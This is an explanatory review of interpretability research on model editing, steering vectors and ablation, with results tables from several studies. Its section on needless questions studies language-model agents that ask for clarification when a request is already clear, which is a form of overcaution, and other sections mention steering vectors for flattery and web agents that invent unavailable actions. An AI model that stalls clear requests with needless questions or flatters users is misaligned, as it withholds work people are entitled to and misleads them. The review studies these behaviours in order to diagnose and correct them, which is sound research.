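Activity along v_disconnected differs between a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, but it cannot affect the answer because the MLP's output matrix maps it to zero. Activity along v_dormant could affect the answer, but it is normally about the same for both prompts. Suppose a researcher copies the activity along v, which combines these two directions, from prompt A into prompt B. This adds (p_A − p_B)v to the activity in prompt B, where p is the position along v. The difference p_A − p_B comes from the disconnected half of v, but adding (p_A − p_B)v also changes the activity along the dormant half. The answer therefore changes, even though the model was not using either half to tell the two landmarks apart.

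Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 XL. Copying the activity along such a direction often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. Copying the MLP's entire activity had little effect. They also showed that ROME edits in a wide range of middle layers are approximately equivalent to an intervention along a single direction, so the edits can work by opening a route that the model did not use before. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) shows that the same kinds of edit can change certain grammatical behaviours, so their success is not specific to facts. The paper calls the idea that MLP weights store knowledge an oversimplification at best.

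### Truthfulness at random attention heads

Editing random sites directly tests how much a successful edit supports a localisation. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, started from an earlier method for making a model more truthful. They worked with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. The edit shifted each head's output by the difference between its average activations on true and false answers.

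At first, localisation looked successful. Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads, and editing the localised heads gave a far better score for truthfulness and informativeness combined (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

Wang and Veitch then replaced this simple edit with the best one they could find for each set of heads. They trained the edit's direction and strength to favour true answers over false ones, but allowed changes only at the chosen heads. The trained edit was about as good at the localised heads as training across all the heads, and it was often just as good at the random heads. Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so they also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these were each enough on their own, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. If that sample is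 representative, about 200 heads in the model would each be enough alone.

A successful edit therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it gives almost no support to the claim that the model represents truthfulness in these 16 heads. Editing the random heads failed with the simple method, but a better edit at the same heads succeeded. A researcher who tried only the simple edit would have concluded that those heads had nothing to do with truthfulness. Wang and Veitch point out that the simple method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edit, so heads on which the probe does badly may also get a noisy direction.

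A trained edit may teach the heads a new function, in which case it shows what they can do, not what they were doing before. That is a good reason not to treat the random heads as places that represent truthfulness. But it applies equally to the trained edit at the localised heads, and it does not make the simple edit's failures any more informative. The localised heads did keep a slight advantage when the model rated fixed answers instead of writing its own. They may have some special role there, although Wang and Veitch caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of localisation either.

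### Needless questions in five model families

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies an agent that asks for clarification when the request is already clear. The agent receives a one-line request (for example, to send the draft addressed to Sam) and a list of three items. It must either act on one item or ask one question. Each request appears twice in the same words, once with a list that makes it clear and once with a list that leaves it ambiguous. A rule with access to the correct item flags needless questions, and an independent human annotator's labels closely matched the rule's. Only five of thirteen model families both asked needless questions and sometimes acted directly on clear requests, so the findings are limited to those five.

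The researchers trained a probe on the activation at the last token before the reply to predict whether the model would ask a question or act. They then moved the activation along the probe's direction and left everything else unchanged. A small push moved it to the average position for cases in which the model acted, and a large push moved it past that point by the distance between the averages for asking and acting. On examples held out from training, the large push turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the family. In the Qwen model, 95% of the resulting actions were on the correct item, so the push had not simply broken the model.

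Random directions changed at most one case in 74, but this control is limited because Zavattari and colleagues ran it only with the method for the small push, which barely moves an activation along a random direction. It rules out a fault in the patching procedure, but not the possibility that a large push in any direction would have worked. A more revealing control used a "style" direction, computed from instructions always to ask or never to ask. With the small push in the gemma model, this direction changed all 76 cases, while the probe's direction changed only 9.

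A second probe tracked whether the model represented the request as ambiguous. In four families, it gave much the same reading whether the model asked needlessly or acted: the request was clear. In the two families where the researchers intervened on this representation, making it more strongly "clear" removed at most one question in 74. The models apparently had the right information and asked anyway. (Phi-4 was the exception, and its needless questions did go with greater internal uncertainty.)

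Zavattari and colleagues also tried to separate asking from style with a sparse autoencoder of about 16,000 features at layer 21 of gemma. Ten features were enough to predict the model's choice almost perfectly. But of the 50 features most associated with asking and the 50 most associated with style, 19 were the same, where chance would give 0.15. They then clamped different groups of features in 78 cases of needless asking:

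| Clamped features | Questions turned into actions |
|---|---|
| Associated with asking but not style | 0 of 78 |
| Associated with style but not asking | 0 of 78 |
| Associated with both | 4 of 78 |
| The ten best predictors | 7 of 78 |

The features specific to asking included ones labelled as detecting choices and unclear situations, and clamping them did nothing. Only clamping the ten predictors had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero, and it also moved the style direction the most. This is some evidence that asking and style are entangled in gemma, but the counts are too low to show much about whether features are worse than other directions. The clamps used the small push, and at that size the original probe direction changed only 9 of 76 cases. A rough check also suggested that the autoencoder reconstructs activations much less accurately at the final formatting token,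 where the intervention took place. The random features were inactive in these cases, so clamping them changed nothing and they could not serve as a matched control.

The researchers next tried to make the correction permanent. For each model, they trained two versions of a LoRA, a small set of adjustable matrices added to the existing weights. One version could change only a band of layers around the site where the direction had worked, while the other could change all layers. They trained both on the same examples, which included corrected mistakes and good replies to preserve. To pass, an edit had to halve the number of times a simulated supervisor intervened, cut the supervisor's total burden by at least 50%, lose no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions, and lose no more than 5 points on a test of general ability.

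| Model | Flipped by large push | Flipped by small push | Edit to the band | Edit to all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 20% | passed 3 of 3 runs | passed 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 83% | 12% | passed 0 of 1 | passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 20% | passed 0 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 16% | passed 0 of 3 | passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 75% | passed 1 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |

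The localised edit consistently beat the edit to all layers only in Qwen, where editing all layers lost too many useful questions and made the model repeat questions the user had already answered. In the other families, it failed in three ways. Gemma and Nemo learned a crude rule and largely or entirely stopped asking, even when the request was ambiguous. OLMo-3 mostly kept the distinction but lost 12 to 15 useful questions per hundred. In Phi-4, the verdict differed between runs, with the supervisor's burden falling by 28%, 49.5% and 72%.

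### Two failed rules and a parsing bug

After the results for Qwen and gemma, Zavattari and colleagues wrote a rule in their project notes for predicting whether a localised edit would work. It should succeed if the asking and style directions are nearly perpendicular, as in Qwen (a cosine of 0.12), and fail if they overlap, as in gemma (0.52). OLMo-3 had a cosine of 0.07, so under this rule the localised edit should have passed and the edit to all layers should have failed. Instead, the localised edit failed and the edit to all layers passed.

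They then wrote down a rule based on depth. The most effective site was about 80% of the way through Qwen and Gemma but 53% of the way through OLMo-3, so perhaps edits near the middle leave too many later layers that can undo them. Both rules correctly predicted that the localised edit would fail in Nemo. For Phi-4, the cosine rule predicted a pass, while the depth rule predicted that the edit would lose too many useful questions. Both predictions were wrong in the first run, where the edit kept enough useful questions but did not reduce the supervisor's burden enough.

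The researchers had also decided in advance when to stop. If the two rules disagreed, they would use the result to choose between them. If the rules agreed and were both wrong, they would report this and stop generalising. The rules instead disagreed and were both wrong, which the plan didn't cover. The researchers followed the plan's evident intention and did not fit a third rule to the same five models.

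The evidence against the cosine rule is solid, because the localised edit failed in all three OLMo-3 runs. The evidence against the depth rule is weaker. Phi-4's second run lost 11 useful questions, as the depth rule predicted, and its third run passed everything, as the cosine rule predicted. If either run had come first, one of the rules would have survived the test. A later, stricter procedure also moved OLMo-3's best site from 53% to 66% of the way through the model, where the depth rule makes no prediction.

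A software bug in the OLMo-3 tests initially made the unedited model look worse than it was, which made every edit look better by comparison. The program read past the end of the model's reply and attached the first word of the next turn to the answer, so a valid action on item "d1" became an action on "d1user", which does not exist. The researchers found the bug by checking whether the unedited model behaved as it had when they first collected the data. After they fixed it, the unedited model's rate of needless questions matched the original rate to within 8 percentage points in all 13 evaluations.

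### Distributed storage, separate questions or a bad editor?

Models probably spread knowledge over many components to some degree, since information builds up across layers, and a local edit may therefore reach only part of it. But this does not explain the main results. If spreading were the obstacle, single-layer edits should usually leave the old fact in place, yet ROME rewrote facts at almost every layer of GPT-J. Tracing was also no better a guide to where to edit for facts that looked concentrated. In the agent study, a push along one direction at one token reversed most decisions, even in families where the localised weight edit failed.

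Another reading is that where knowledge is stored and where it can be changed are separate questions. Hase and colleagues favour a version of this, and it fits the evidence best. It explains why edits succeed at places that tracing does not identify, and why changing the correct belief about ambiguity has almost no effect on the agent's behaviour. But on this reading, neither failed nor successful edits are evidence about where knowledge is stored, so ROME's success in the middle layers no longer confirms that facts are stored there. Tracing then needs support from other kinds of evidence, such as its agreement with ablation in LLaDA and Dream.

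The editing method can also be at fault, and in some of these cases it clearly was. In Alpaca-7B, a simple edit to the random heads failed, but a trained one succeeded. In gemma, steering along the asking direction reduced the supervisor's burden by 63% when the researchers applied it only if one probe indicated a clear request and the other indicated that the model was about to ask. With a weight edit, the model has to learn that condition itself. Zavattari and colleagues varied the number of layers the edit could change in gemma. Three layers were too few for the model to learn the corrections, and 8 to 12 were enough for it to learn "never ask". It learned to ask when it should only when the edit could change 18 of the 26 layers. The narrow edit apparently failed because it had too little capacity for the conditional rule, so its failure doesn't mean the researchers had found the wrong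 site.

Even with a better editor, a failed edit would not show that the knowledge is stored elsewhere. The trained edits in Alpaca-7B made localised and random heads look more alike. The failed Space Needle edit at layer 6 would be evidence that the fact is elsewhere only if the editor succeeded mainly at the layers that store a fact, and ROME does not seem to be that selective. It nearly always works at layer 6 of GPT-J, so a failure there is a reason to check the code and settings first.

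Sometimes the cause is in the prompt rather than the weights. Zavattari and colleagues originally planned to study agents that asked a reasonable question, received an answer and then asked again, which happened in 45% to 67% of episodes across three models. Before looking inside the models, they changed the prompt to include the agent's earlier question. The repeated questions disappeared in both models on which they tested the change. If they had started with a weight edit and it had failed, they might have searched other layers for a problem caused by a missing line in the prompt.

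## Why does steering fail when the direction seems right?

Since 2024, several groups have steered along directions that seemed well founded and found that the effect was tiny, appeared only on some inputs or went the wrong way. These results are less encouraging than the agent study, in which steering stopped most needless questions even when localised weight edits failed, making it look like the more dependable test of a hypothesis. The failure can come from the direction or from another part of the experiment, and the results often contain enough detail to tell which.

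### Building a vector from contrasting prompts

Many steering vectors come from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In a widely used method called contrastive activation addition, a researcher who wants a vector for flattery collects several hundred questions, each with a flattering answer and a blunt one, labelled (A) and (B). The model reads every question twice, once followed by the letter of the flattering answer and once by the letter of the blunt one. At a chosen layer L, the researcher records the activation a_L at that letter and averages the differences over all N questions:

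v = (1/N) Σ [a_L(x, y₊) − a_L(x, y₋)]

Here x is the question, y₊ is the flattering answer and y₋ is the blunt one. Anything the two versions share cancels out. The researcher steers by adding λv to the residual stream at layer L, where λ sets the strength.

The vector captures every systematic difference between the two versions, including those unrelated to flattery. If the flattering answer were always (A), the vector would partly represent the letter A. Researchers therefore assign the letters at random.

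### Averages that hide reversals

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on a much broader range of behaviours than earlier work had. They built one for each of 40 datasets, most of them about a single trait or opinion, in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question had two lettered answers. The researchers compared the letters' logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. They subtracted the other letter's logit from the desired letter's at seven steering strengths (λ) from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a line to the differences, and called its slope "steerability". If the difference rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range, the steerability is 1. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the desired answer.

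Earlier work had mostly reported average effects. When Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions, they found a wide range of slopes, including negative ones, in every dataset. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the questions. The average effect can still be positive, so a researcher who reports only that would call the vector a success.

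Some of the variation came from the answer format. One dataset tests whether a model accepts correction, and its vector worked better when the desired answer was (B). Another tests whether a model knows that it is a language model, and its vector worked better when the desired answer was (A). Many vectors also had more effect when the desired answer was "Yes" than "No". This bias remained even though the researchers had balanced the data. In some datasets, the answer's letter and wording explained a large part of the variation between questions, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

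Some behaviours barely responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that the data may have been too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or that what people call one behaviour may be several in the model. Only the first explanation is compatible with the original hypothesis, and the experiment could not distinguish between the three.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between examples and was often reversed. No type was clearly best, although the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. Steering worked better when the activation differences a_L(x, y₊) − a_L(x, y₋) for individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the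 two kinds of answer were well separated.

Both properties can be checked before steering. If the differences point in many directions, their average may not represent any common direction. A steering failure is then evidence against the hypothesis that the behaviour has a single direction. This evidence isn't conclusive, because badly written pairs could also make the differences point in many directions.

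### The same methods on 36 models

A direction can also work in the model where researchers first tried it and fail in others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three existing methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the three is contrastive activation addition, so the results add to Tan and colleagues' findings but don't replicate them.

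Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. A model that sees "hot: cold, tall: short" will usually continue with opposites. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads while the model reads ten such examples, and adding it should make the model do the task without examples. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer, copied from a prompt with five examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 tasks, such as naming opposites, capitals and translations, and measured how often each vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that five examples give.

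Function vectors with default settings worked in 20% of combinations of model and task, and task vectors worked in 35%. Searching over the number of heads and the strength of the vector raised the rate for function vectors to 52%, so a large share of their failures with default settings were faults in the intervention. The 52% is generous because it uses the best result over every setting tried.

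Some of the remaining failures count against the hypothesis behind function vectors, that a few attention heads carry the task. In one Mistral model, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. The best layer for adding the vector also varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models no layer worked.

The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's final predictions with those of an earlier layer. It assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers. DoLa clearly helped the first Llama model, which its inventors had also tested, but did little for most of the other nine models. In Qwen 2 72B, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness fell from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues then examined the assumption directly. In the models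 they plotted, the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer could do little to distinguish them.

### One wrong sign in five models

Most of these studies don't explain why one model responds to steering and another doesn't. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) applied one procedure to five models and investigated the one in which it failed. They studied a single-token mistake, in which the model writes one wrong plus or minus sign during a long calculation and does everything afterwards correctly. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 as the determinant of a matrix when the right answer was 83.

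The researchers collected 3,253 correct and wrong solutions to problems involving determinants of 4×4 matrices or integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign with each use. They replayed each solution up to the sign in question and measured the lead of the sign the model wrote, which is its logit minus the logit of the other sign.

To see where the lead arises, they used the logit lens, which takes the residual stream at an earlier layer and converts it into logits as the model's final step would. They called a sign "late" if its lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. The sign was late in 70% to 100% of the errors with a clear enough lead, depending on the model and task. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, had the highest shares, with 97% for determinants and 100% for calculus.

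Agarwal and colleagues did not get their direction from contrasting prompts. A model's output matrix has one vector for each token, and they subtracted the vector for "+" from the vector for "−", adjusted the result for the model's final rescaling, and gave it length 1. With this direction d, they changed the output h of two late layers:

h → h − α(h·d)d

Setting α = 1 ablates the direction. At α = 3, the strength used for the main results, the part of h along d is multiplied by −2, so a push towards minus becomes a push towards plus, and vice versa. The table shows how often this flipped a minus sign in the error cases. A "stamp" is a layer that pushes towards minus whichever sign the model is writing, and an "amplifier" is a layer that pushes towards the sign the model is about to write.

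| Model | Late layers, in determinant errors | Late errors, determinants | Flipped, determinants | Flipped, calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | stamp | 72% | 33 of 84 (39%) | 33 of 61 (54%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | unclear | 95% | 62 of 185 (34%) | 69 of 91 (76%) |
| Phi-4-14B | mixed | 97% | 6 of 173 (3%) | 4 of 108 (4%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | amplifier | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 21 of 26 (81%) |
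| Qwen-2.5-72B | stamp | 80% | 11 of 39 (28%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |

Pushing h by the same amount in a random direction flipped 1 of the 923 cases, which rules out general disturbance as the explanation. But this is a weak control, because d comes from the output vectors of the two signs. Changing h along d near the end of the network therefore changes the signs' logits almost directly, while a random direction barely affects them. The comparison between models is more informative.

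Flipping the sign also doesn't mean the model solved the problem. Nine of the 42 flips in Llama changed a correct minus to a wrong plus. The researchers scored only the sign because, at high steering strengths, the models often failed to reach a readable final answer when they wrote out the rest of the solution.

### Why Phi-4's signs did not flip

On determinants, the edit lowered the minus signs' lead by an average of 8.8 logits in Phi-4 and 4.5 in Llama, yet the signs flipped ten times as often in Llama.

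One reason is that Phi-4's leads are so large. In the first batch of determinant errors, the median lead was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and less in Mistral. A lead of 17.8 logits makes the minus sign about 50 million times as probable as the plus sign. The edit left about 58% of that lead, or about 10 logits, so the minus sign was still about 30,000 times as probable. Only two cases in that analysis flipped at the standard strength, and they had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75 logits.

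However, a large lead can't be the whole explanation, because this edit removes a share of the lead instead of a fixed amount. At α = 3, it removes three times what the two edited layers contribute, so, as a rough rule, the sign flips only if those layers supply more than a third of the lead. In Phi-4, about 15 MLP layers push towards the written sign, and the two edited ones account for only 19% of that push on determinants and 26% on calculus. Three times 19% is 57%, which is too little to flip the sign. The measured cut was smaller, at about 42%, and attention heads, which the edit leaves unchanged, also contribute to the lead.

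Llama's calculus errors fit the same rule. Their average lead was also large, 14.6 logits in the held-out cases (the ones researchers set aside for the final test). But the edit lowered the minus signs' lead by 20.7 logits, and 13 of 14 flipped. In Phi-4, the corresponding errors had an average lead of 22.0 logits, but the edit removed 15.1, and 3 of 68 flipped.

Agarwal and colleagues also replaced the outputs of all 15 layers in Phi-4 with their averages. The lead fell by only 1.34 logits, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated. In another test, removing the direction from the layers they had identified as responsible lowered the lead in held-out determinant errors by 0.19 logits, while removing it from random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 2.70.

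These results make it odd that the paper calls Phi-4 the best-localised model. The 97% figure describes when the lead peaks, and the last quarter of Phi-4 contains ten layers. If localisation means identifying the parts responsible for a behaviour, Phi-4 is arguably the worst localised of the five. The study shows convincingly that late timing does not predict steerability. It is weaker evidence that steering can fail at a site that has been correctly identified.

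The direction does influence the sign in Phi-4. At α = 12, editing a single layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and editing a different layer flipped 29 of 40 calculus errors. But the average push on the calculus errors was larger than any lead in the set, so that edit was closer to overpowering the model than to controlling it. When the researchers set the strength for each case from its measured response, they flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 calculus errors. A researcher can check the size of the lead before steering, because it is the difference between two output scores of the unmodified model. The paper states that both the lead and the spread over layers are measurable only by intervening, which may be true of the spread.

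### A failure predicted in advance

Before scoring the held-out cases for each model, Agarwal and colleagues fixed six predictions with numerical pass marks. For Phi-4, they predicted a null result: steering would flip no more than 10% of signs. It flipped 6 of 145, or 4.1%. (This count includes plus signs and leaves out cases where the written sign had no lead to begin with.)

They withdrew one pass mark before taking any measurements, and 23 of the remaining 29 predictions came true. Four of the six misses were in Gemma, where the layers chosen in advance were not the best ones. The count is slightly inflated because it includes an exploratory test in Llama and a prediction about timing in Phi-4 that fell short on calculus (92.2%, against a required 95%). The paper also lists the layers fixed in advance for Gemma inconsistently, as 55 and 58 in one place and 58 and 60 in another.

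The researchers set the pass marks using the first batch of cases, so the successful prediction mainly shows that Phi-4's resistance repeats on new problems. This makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. The prediction does not test whether large leads and many layers explain the resistance, an idea that came from exploratory analysis of the first batch.

### Do amplifier layers resist steering?

Agarwal and colleagues propose a rule for predicting steerability: subtraction works on layers that write a fixed sign and works less well on layers that amplify the chosen sign. Their own results for Llama contradict this. Its late layers are the clearest amplifiers in the study, yet the edit flipped 35% of the minus signs on determinants and 81% on calculus, compared with 28% and 37% in Qwen, whose layers write a fixed sign. Phi-4, the model that prompted the rule, is a poor example of it because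 it has one layer of each kind.

The formula gives no reason to expect the rule either, since it reverses the contribution of an amplifier just as it reverses that of a stamp. The distinction is better at predicting what happens to plus signs. Reversing a fixed push towards minus should leave a plus sign alone or strengthen it, and on determinants the edit flipped none of the 104 wrong plus signs in Qwen and 2 of 131 in Gemma. Reversing an amplifier should weaken either sign, and the edit flipped 29 of 68 in Llama. (It flipped none of Llama's 72 correct plus signs, though, which the distinction doesn't explain.)

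### A direction for minus, not for error

The edit made many correct signs wrong. If d represented error, the edit would have corrected wrong signs and left correct ones alone. In Llama, it turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinant solutions into wrong plus signs, and all 24 in calculus solutions. It did the same to 74 of 126 in Gemma's determinant solutions and 66 of 159 in Qwen's. It was even less selective in Mistral, where it spoiled most of the correct signs, both plus and minus.

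This failure is unsurprising in hindsight, because the difference between the output vectors for "−" and "+" contains no information about which sign a problem requires. The same late layers write both right and wrong signs, and the researchers found little in them specific to errors. In Llama, for example, they replaced a layer's activation in wrong solutions with the average from correct solutions in which the model wrote the same sign. This repaired 8 of 189 errors at one layer and none at another.

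The intervention corrected up to 81% of errors but also made 131 correct answers wrong, so the direction was effective but wrongly labeled as targeting mistakes. Someone who tested it only on errors would have missed this and might have accepted the label. A researcher can mislabel a direction for flattery or deception in the same way by steering only the cases that need correcting.

### Directions tied to a prompt format

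Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, did measure the damage to valid cases and found a different problem. They studied an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that browses live websites. At each step the agent receives a list of available actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For instance, it would try to use a search box on a page that didn't have one.

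The researchers trained probes to tell these invented actions from valid ones and steered along the probes' directions. The best direction came from layer 17, at the point where the agent starts to specify a page element. It corrected 85.4% of invented actions and spoiled 7.0% of valid ones. When they changed the list from JSON to a numbered list and kept the tasks the same, the same vector at the same strength corrected 58.1% and still spoiled 7.0%. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 41 invented actions in the first format and 31 in the second, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the correction rate fell by a similar amount at the two lower strengths they compared.

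The probe had probably picked up details of the format as well. But some steering vectors depend less on wording. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built function vectors for 12 short word tasks in six models and tried each vector on eight wordings of its task. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on forming the past tense was 89% with the original wording and 79% with the others, and accuracy on opposites was 74% in both cases. The largest drop in that model was in English-to-Spanish translation, from 83% to 66%. These prompts are much shorter and simpler than a web agent's, which may be why the vectors worked so well with other wordings.

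### Readable and usable directions

A concept can be easy to read at a point where steering works poorly. In the web-agent study, a probe could identify invented actions from the first layer onwards at the point where the agent begins to write the element's name. But when Aghzal and colleagues tried steering at two layers there, they corrected at most 46.3% of invented actions and spoiled at least 10.1% of valid ones. The agent has already written part of the action by then, so the probe may be detecting a decision that is too late to change. In the needless-questions study, the probe for ambiguous requests was similarly accurate but of little use for steering.

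Nadaf checked 72 combinations of task and model for cases where an answer was readable but steering failed, and for the reverse. He counted an answer as readable if the logit lens placed it among the ten most probable tokens in more than 10% of examples at some layer, and steering as working if the vector gave more than 10% accuracy. Nadaf had expected to find readable answers where steering failed, but found only 3 such cases. In 10 cases, steering worked although the answer was not readable. For example, the vector for capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B gave 88% accuracy when added at layer 4, while the lens detected the answer in at most 5.6% of examples.

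Some of this gap probably comes from the measurements. Steering counted as a success if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, but the lens score requires the answer to come immediately. Even after successful steering, the lens score for capitals in this model never rose above 7.8%, which suggests that the two scores measure different things. The lens also misses information in other forms. A small neural network trained on the activations recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. Three of the other 5 involved naming an object's colour, where a probe can score above 80% by guessing common colours, so the test could hardly have detected anything more.

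In their study of sign errors, Agarwal and colleagues argue that if a model determined the sign early and carried it forward, the lens would show it in the middle layers. In Nadaf's models, however, answers usually became readable only in the later layers, while steering vectors worked best when applied in early ones. A late peak in the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model determined the sign late, and steering Phi-4 might work at an earlier layer even though the lens results didn't point to one.

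### Tracing a failure to its cause

The table lists the causes of steering failure found in these studies, along with the results that suggest each one. The last column shows which part of the test was at fault.

| Cause of the failure | Trace it leaves in the results | Part of the test to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The vector includes the answer letter or a word such as "Yes" | The effect changes when the desired answer has a different letter or wording | Tool |
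| The behaviour has no single direction | Differences between training pairs point in many directions, and steering reverses on many inputs | Hypothesis, if the pairs are sound |
| The layer, strength or number of heads is wrong | The effect appears when the settings change, and holds up on new inputs | Method of intervening |
| The model's lead for its original answer is too large | The lead shrinks as predicted, but only answers with small leads change | Method of intervening (too weak), or evaluation (counts only changed answers) |
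| Many layers produce the behaviour | The edited layers supply a small share of the effect, and editing them does no more than editing random layers | Hypothesis about the site |
| The direction represents something broader than its label | Steering changes correct cases as readily as incorrect ones | Hypothesis about the meaning |
| The direction depends on the prompt format | The effect weakens when the format changes and the content stays the same | Tool |
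| The concept is readable at a point where the model no longer uses it | A probe is accurate there, but steering works better at another token or layer | Hypothesis about use, or the choice of site |
| The push is so strong that it damages the model | Corrections fall and spoiled answers rise as the strength increases | Method of intervening |

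## If removing a component changes nothing, was it irrelevant?

Ablation removes a component completely, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a strength, as they do with steering. If the model then behaves as before, the component may still have contributed to the behaviour, because ablation only tests whether it was necessary. If two lamps light a room, switching off either one still leaves enough light to read by.

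Most interpretability experiments test whether an effect disappears without its supposed cause, which is the philosopher David Lewis's criterion for causal dependence. Lewis noted that something can be a cause without meeting this criterion. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that such experiments will systematically miss causes when any one of several is enough to produce the effect.

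### Two components that can each do the job

In a hypothetical model that favours the right answer by 3 logits, component A adds 3 logits to that margin. A later component, B, adds 3 minus whatever A added.

| Components removed | A's push | B's push | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either component alone has no effect, but removing both eliminates the whole lead. A researcher who tests components one at a time would dismiss both as irrelevant.

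The opposite experiment does find both components. If the researcher starts with both disabled and restores either one, the lead returns to 3. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this arrangement an OR gate and contrast it with an AND gate, where the behaviour needs both components. Removing either component of an AND gate breaks the behaviour, while restoring only one when both are disabled does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that removal tests cannot recover a complete OR gate and that restoration tests cannot recover a complete AND gate.

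In a well-documented case, GPT-2 small continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads are largely responsible for producing that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's lead for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the three heads together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

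Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of that component on the intact model. They therefore remove the known heads first, then check which remaining heads become more important. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so general disruption to the model does not explain the result.

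After a null result, a researcher can check whether removing the component makes another component matter more. If it does, the removed component was probably doing something. Removing more components at once does not always produce a large effect. In Phi-4, replacing the outputs of 15 layers barely reduced the lead for the wrong sign.

### How self-repair works

The researchers who mapped the GPT-2 circuit in 2022 suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which ruled it out as a general explanation. For each layer, they measured how much it directly raised the logit of the model's preferred token, and how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output. The fall should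 be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since removing a layer can also disrupt later ones, but it was usually smaller. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the logit more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower it, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in individual attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, using ordinary text and several families of models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after removing a head, minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

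Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that the model did better without the head. Part of the self-repair came from rescaling. Before producing its output, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, which magnifies everything that is left. This made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, although they warn that the figure is imprecise. Another part came from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

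Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for slightly more than half of the model's verdict. Instead of simply deleting these neurons, they varied the neurons' signal in steps and measured how much later parts of the network contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on in an emergency should contribute the same amount until the signal gets weak enough, and then jump. The contributions instead followed roughly a straight line:

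contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ distinguishable from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the part contributed more as the signal weakened. If own is 2 and γ is −2, a part contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when the signal is absent. The part follows the same rule in both cases, although it looks like a backup that switches on when the signal is removed. Component B in the example above also follows one rule throughout, since it always contributes 3 minus A's contribution.

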